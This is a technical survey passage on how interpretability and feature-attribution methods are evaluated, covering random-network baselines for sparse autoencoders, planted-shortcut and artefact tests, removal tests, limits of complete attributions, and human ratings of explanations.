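Randomising a network's weights showed that some attribution methods hardly depended on the trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the normal models, untrained ones and ones whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

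A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text had activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. When the models were small, random networks scored lower relative to trained ones. Earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess games also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

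The descriptions of the random networks may have been accurate. One feature of an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether it referred to people or shoes. A random network still gives the same word a similar representation each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything in training.

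Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but in random models they remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim that an average interpretability score can't establish that autoencoders learn something useful from trained models. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful from them.

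Korznikov and colleagues extended the test in 2026 by using a trained language model and restricting the autoencoder instead. On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted autoencoders scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

The most successful version was only partly random, because each decoder direction could move until its similarity to the random starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the decoder stayed completely fixed, the share of variance the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score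 above 0.7. The tests therefore detect some learning, but they barely distinguish a full search for features from a heavily restricted one.

### The dead salmon and random baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the many statistical comparisons it made, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs. The paper produces a similar result by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and finding activations that correlate with whether the sentence is positive.

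Correcting for multiple comparisons removes those correlations, but a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance. This is probably because a random network preserves information about which words it received, and some words indicate sentiment. It is therefore more useful to compare a trained network's result with the same analysis of a random network than with chance. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The difference can still be small, since a score of 0.90 would pass this test if all the copies scored 0.87.

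*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this correction a low bar. Comparison with a random network can show that a finding depends on training, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both depend on training, such as the two redundant pathways. The paper recommends testing whether the evidence singles out one explanation and, if not, reporting all the explanations that fit. It also answers the objection that a network implements one particular algorithm by pointing out that researchers would still need evidence to tell that algorithm from its rivals.

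### Where internal explanations differ from attributions

Attribution methods all score the same words or pixels, so their results are easy to compare. Autoencoders create their own units, and two runs may divide the same information differently. Low overlap between their features is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a disagreement between two LIME runs over the same word's score. Comparing what the explanations predict is more informative than counting the features or edges they share.

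Researchers can make these comparisons by changing the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends three tests: whether removing a feature removes its concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether the feature affects only that concept. A feature can fail the first test when another feature carries the same information. Passing the other two does not prove that the model normally uses the feature, since Korznikov and colleagues obtained good editing scores with restricted autoencoders.

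We can compare dictionaries A and B in the same way. If both correctly predict how every intervention that matters to the user will change the output, the user can choose whichever is more convenient. If they predict different outputs for some intervention, running the model with that intervention will show that at least one is wrong.

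## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Researchers can check an attribution directly if they control what the model learns. In a known-answer test, they plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the attribution method finds it. They know the right answer from how they built the data, so they don't need a second explanation for comparison or anyone's opinion about which words should matter.

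### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in three English datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Wikipedia comments that are either toxic or harmless. They invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original texts and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
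- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

To make a shortcut example, they took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone predicted the label.

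Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on new texts that all contained it. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them revealed the label. Adding the planted examples lowered average accuracy on the ordinary task by no more than 0.6 percentage points on any dataset.

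Bastings and colleagues then scored each attribution method by its precision:

precision = (planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table gives the average precision on SST2 for a recurrent network (LSTM) and for BERT. SST2 texts average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would find a single planted token about 5% of the time.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
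|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients from a placeholder token | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

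The first two rows use the same gradient. Each token's embedding has many dimensions, so its gradient is a list of numbers that software has to reduce to one score. Taking the list's L2 norm (its length as a vector) works almost perfectly for BERT, while taking its mean lets positive and negative values cancel. Another group's concurrent study used the mean and found single planted tokens in only 12–13% of cases. Bastings and colleagues attribute that low figure to the mean, but their own test of the mean reached about 41%, so something else probably contributed.

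No method does best everywhere. Gradient times input finds all of the single planted tokens in the LSTM but only 29% of them in BERT, while the gradient's length does well for BERT but finds only about one token of each pair in the LSTM. On the toxicity data, where the gradient's length had a precision of 0.54 for the LSTM's context shortcut, a reader would have to go down to the 26th token on average to find both planted tokens, because the method ranked one near the top and the other far down.

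For BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero have the same precision to two decimal places on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Their agreement would have given no reason to suspect that they usually missed the single token. They may fail because BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before using it. If the software computes the attribution for the embedding before this step, making the embedding longer or shorter barely changes the output, so the slope in the embedding's own direction is close to zero. Gradient times input measures this slope, so its ranking would then consist mostly of small numerical leftovers. The gradient's length doesn't have this problem because it includes the slopes in all other directions.

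The results also show that steadier scores are more accurate when sampling noise is obscuring a mostly correct answer. This was true of LIME, whose precision for BERT on the ordered pairs in IMDB rose from 0.44 to 0.70 when the number of samples was raised from 100 to 1,000. Raising it to 3,000 added only 0.01. Raising the number of steps in Integrated Gradients from 100 to 1,000 made little difference because the calculation had already settled, though for BERT it had often settled on a wrong answer.

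Each figure comes from one trained model and one run. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's length for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT, but a length is never negative, so it can't show which label a token favours. They warn that models of other sizes or designs may give different results, so their ranking of methods needs a new test before it is applied to large language models.

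### Planting an artefact in photographs

Planting a cue in the data makes the right explanation known only if the model needs that cue to predict the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that some earlier tests did not meet this condition. One of them paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and counted an attribution as correct only if it highlighted the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images, it was accurate on the background alone and on the animal alone, so no one could say which it had used.

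They make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Under the benchmark, an object that correlates with the label should receive a high score, but a scene classifier can ignore the object if the background is enough to predict the label.

They solve this by breaking the link between the original image and its label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then alter the images according to the new labels. With r = 0.5, the new label is independent of the original image, so only the alteration predicts it. A network that ignores the alteration would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁰ of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images.

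Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart after such a reassignment. In the positive class, they blurred part of each image, changed its brightness or hue, or added noise or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these a correct map should give nearly all its weight to the region F where the alteration can occur:

Attr%(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

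where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have given them 40%.

This measure is stricter than asking whether a person would notice the artefact. Suppose a watermark covers 2 of 100 pixels, and a map scores those two pixels 10 and all the others 0.1. The watermark would stand out but receive only 67% of the total score, because the small scores elsewhere add up. A map with a share of 69% may therefore be useful if the region is small, but nearly useless if the region covers half the image.

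If only the positive images have a watermark, the network can recognise a negative image by the empty corner, and a correct map should highlight that corner. The methods were often worse at detecting an absent watermark than one that was present. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark to test its effect, but it can't create one by hiding parts of an image. A map for a negative prediction can therefore mislead people about why the network made it.

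Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks exceeded 97% accuracy, which they could achieve only by using the articles. Over 11 training runs, the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received an average of 10.3% of the attention. These networks were BiLSTMs, so attention to other positions may have picked up the articles indirectly, but a person reading the attention map would still have missed the cue.

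They also tested rationale models, which are two-part classifiers like the one Ju and colleagues built. One part selects words, and the other predicts the label from them. These models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles in one half of a review matched the label and those in the other half did not. One kind of rationale model then often selected irrelevant articles in place of relevant ones, though its structure guarantees that the prediction depends on the selected words. This can happen because the predicting part doesn't have to use every word it receives.

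### Whether planted cues are too easy to find

Invented tokens and watermarks that predict the label perfectly may be easier to find than natural cues, which usually predict it imperfectly and may be spread over many words. Results on text support this. On IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from perfect for single tokens to 0.35 when the LSTM needed a second token for context. A good score on the simplest shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a method will find subtler ones. A bad score is more informative, because a method that misses a token that fully determines the label is unlikely to do better when the signal is weaker.

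Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each alteration was, for instance by changing the size of the watermark's text. SHAP consistently gave more credit to a more visible watermark, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a steady trend. Visibility by itself therefore does not explain when the methods succeeded or failed.

More natural tests are also less clear-cut. With r = 0.8, the bird predicts the label 80% of the time, and a network can use both the bird and the artefact. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide credit for the network's accuracy between the two. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, at most 0.8 with the bird alone, and 1 with the artefact, whether or not the bird is included. The artefact's value is then at least ½(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 and the bird's at most ½(0.3 + 0) = 0.15, so the artefact should get at least 70% of the credit. Many maps gave it less.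 But this calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas a map explains one prediction, so a share below 70% on some images is not necessarily an error.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their attribution method before interpreting a real model. Developers would train a similar model on data with a planted cue of the kind they fear, then apply the method to that model. The result is more relevant to their own model than a published ranking of methods, but the test can only cover cues they thought of in advance.

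### Deleting the highlighted features

Removal tests need no planted cue, so researchers can apply them to any model. They either delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, or keep only those features and measure how much of the output remains. The outcome depends on which version they choose. Suppose a model computes max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5x₃, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. When all three features equal 1, the full output is 1.5.

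| Test | Ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ | Ranking x₃, x₁, x₂ | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top feature | falls by 0 | falls by 0.5 | second |
| Delete the top two | falls by 1 | falls by 0.5 | first |
| Keep only the top feature | 1 remains | 0.5 remains | first |

The first row illustrates an objection from Zhou and colleagues. When either of two features is enough for the prediction, deleting one doesn't change it, so the deleted feature wrongly appears useless in the test.

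Ju, Zhang and colleagues call removal tests a logic trap because they use one attribution method to judge another. If the test deletes one word at a time and ranks words by the fall in confidence, leave-one-out gets a perfect score by definition, whether or not it is the right way to divide credit.

Removal also produces inputs that the model never saw in training. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) reports that a VGG-16 network's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster when pixels were removed in random order than in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. Random deletions may have done more damage because they leave specks that disrupt edges and textures across the whole image, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a connected patch whose removal leaves the rest intact. This explanation is more likely than the usual reading of the test, which is that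 the random scores had found the more important pixels.

Hase, Xie and Bansal propose addressing this by training the model on inputs with missing features, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar when someone tests an explanation. This requires retraining, and the explanation then describes the retrained model. Training on random deletions also may not prepare the model for the unusual fragments that a search picks out, like those that input reduction finds.

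ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images and trains a new network on what remains. If the new network does much worse, the deleted pixels must have held information that the others did not. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, but it is not the network that the attributions explained. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only x₁ when x₂ would have served equally well. An attribution that credits x₁ is correct, but when x₁ is removed, a retrained model uses x₂ instead and loses no accuracy, so the attribution fails the test. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each change in the number of deleted pixels requires training another network.

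An explanation can also score well by highlighting nearly everything. One common test multiplies the image by its heatmap, which darkens pixels with low scores, and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The original version of Fake-CAM, the control in Xu-Darme and colleagues' stability comparison, gives full importance to every pixel except one in a corner. Multiplying by this map barely changes the image, so the confidence hardly falls and Fake-CAM beats leading methods. A test could rule out this trick by requiring that a small set of pixels preserve the prediction and that deleting the same set destroy it, but the problems with unfamiliar inputs would remain.

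Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. The example with three features shows how this can happen even when the calculations are correct. A removal test is most useful when the deletion resembles a change that could occur in practice, such as a blank field on a loan application, because the altered input is then realistic and its effect is worth knowing in itself.

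### What complete attributions cannot answer

Some attributions fail even when they are computed exactly and the baseline is well chosen. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that, if the possible models are varied enough, attributions that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing on some questions about how a model behaves near the input. An attribution method is linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

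Two models with a single feature x show the reason. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| | f = x | f = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Any complete attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising x slightly will raise the output. The answer is yes for one model and no for the other, but the attribution is 1 for both. A user who answers yes with probability p is right with probability p about the first model and 1 − p about the second. If both models are equally likely, the user is right half the time, whatever p is.

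The same problem arises in models with many features, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear in the model. The second function equals the first plus 2x − 2x², which is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so both methods give this extra term a score of 0 when the baseline is zero. Adding the term to a larger model for any feature whose value is 1 therefore leaves every attribution unchanged but lowers the slope for that feature by 2.

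The result does not hold if the user knows that the model is linear, because the extra term is then impossible and the attribution is enough to answer the question. The result also requires that the question be about small changes near the input, while the attribution compares the input with a more distant baseline. A user who wants to know how much x contributed relative to the baseline gets the correct answer of 1 for both models. The user can also answer the original question with the plain gradient, which is not complete and gives slopes of 1 and −1, or by running the model at 1.1.

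Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. The example shows a different problem, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on both models, but their agreement does not help tell the models apart.

### Human judgement and the rejection of explanations

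People can also grade explanations, but the reason they consider right may not be the model's. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a confirmation bias in which people who see a map highlight the object conclude that the network used the object, even when it used something else. The Pointing Game turns this kind of judgement into a metric by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object.

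Wang and Wang tested the Pointing Game with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose weights give an exact breakdown of each class score. Its explanations scored 100%. They then changed the weights on the top left pixel so that it contributed the most to every class score. All the class scores rose by the same amount, so the predictions and the accuracy of 79.51% did not change, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

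The new explanation is right about the raw score, but the metric's penalty may still be justified. A pixel that raises every class's raw score equally changes neither the predicted class nor the probabilities. An explanation of the model's confidence should therefore give that pixel a score of zero, and the highest-scoring pixel might then be back inside the box.

Their other example avoids this ambiguity. They altered ImageNet photographs imperceptibly, raising an untrained VGG-16 network's accuracy on them from 0.102% to 99.956%. The network had learned nothing about objects, so its success had to come from the alterations. Its Grad-CAM maps looked much less convincing than those of a trained network, but a faithful map for this network would not need to look convincing.

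*Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement for a different purpose. Its system, ULER, learns from people's ratings which explanations users would find unsatisfactory. When ULER predicts a low rating, it withholds both the model's prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person.

One of the simpler rules compared with ULER rejected the least stable explanations. Stability was the average correlation between ten runs of the explanation method on the same prediction. On average over eight datasets, ULER let through about 24% fewer low-quality explanations than the stability rule, 21% fewer than a rule based on faithfulness and 31% fewer than random rejection. These averages imply that the stability rule let through only about 9% fewer than random rejection.

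That comparison used a random forest in place of a human expert. An explanation of the tested model counted as low-quality if it correlated too weakly with the forest's explanation of the same case. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would count as low-quality if the two models made their predictions in different ways. The weak result for stability therefore shows that repeatable explanations need not match those of another model, but it doesn't show how they compare with human opinion.

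A later version of the system, REX, counts stability and faithfulness as part of an explanation's quality, along with plausibility. Stradiotti and colleagues trained versions of REX that each used only one of these properties. They report the AUROC, the chance that a good explanation gets a higher score than a bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one set of tests, the version that used only stability had an AUROC of 0.50 on breast cancer records, 0.61 on sleep recordings and 0.82 on descriptions of celebrities' faces. Even these results probably overstate how well stability predicts what people would accept, because stability was already part of the definition of quality.

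In a separate study about football, real people rated SHAP explanations for 1,050 shots. For each shot, five participants saw the predicted chance of a goal and the explanation, and judged how well it matched the one they would give themselves. ULER's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for an existing metric trained on human ratings. Stradiotti and colleagues did not test the stability rule on these ratings. The ratings were hard to predict even for a system trained on them, and even after the researchers had removed the explanations on which participants disagreed most.

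The question in the football study measures plausibility, so a low rating can mean that either the explanation or the model is wrong. Passing such cases to a person is sensible either way. In an example from the paper, a doctor distrusts an AI system's advice because it cites the size of a skin lesion, which the doctor considers irrelevant. But the study's system also hides the explanation from the user, and an explanation that people find absurd may be the one that reveals a fault in the model, as the weight on "Posting" did. Developers who use such a filter should keep and examine the rejected explanations.
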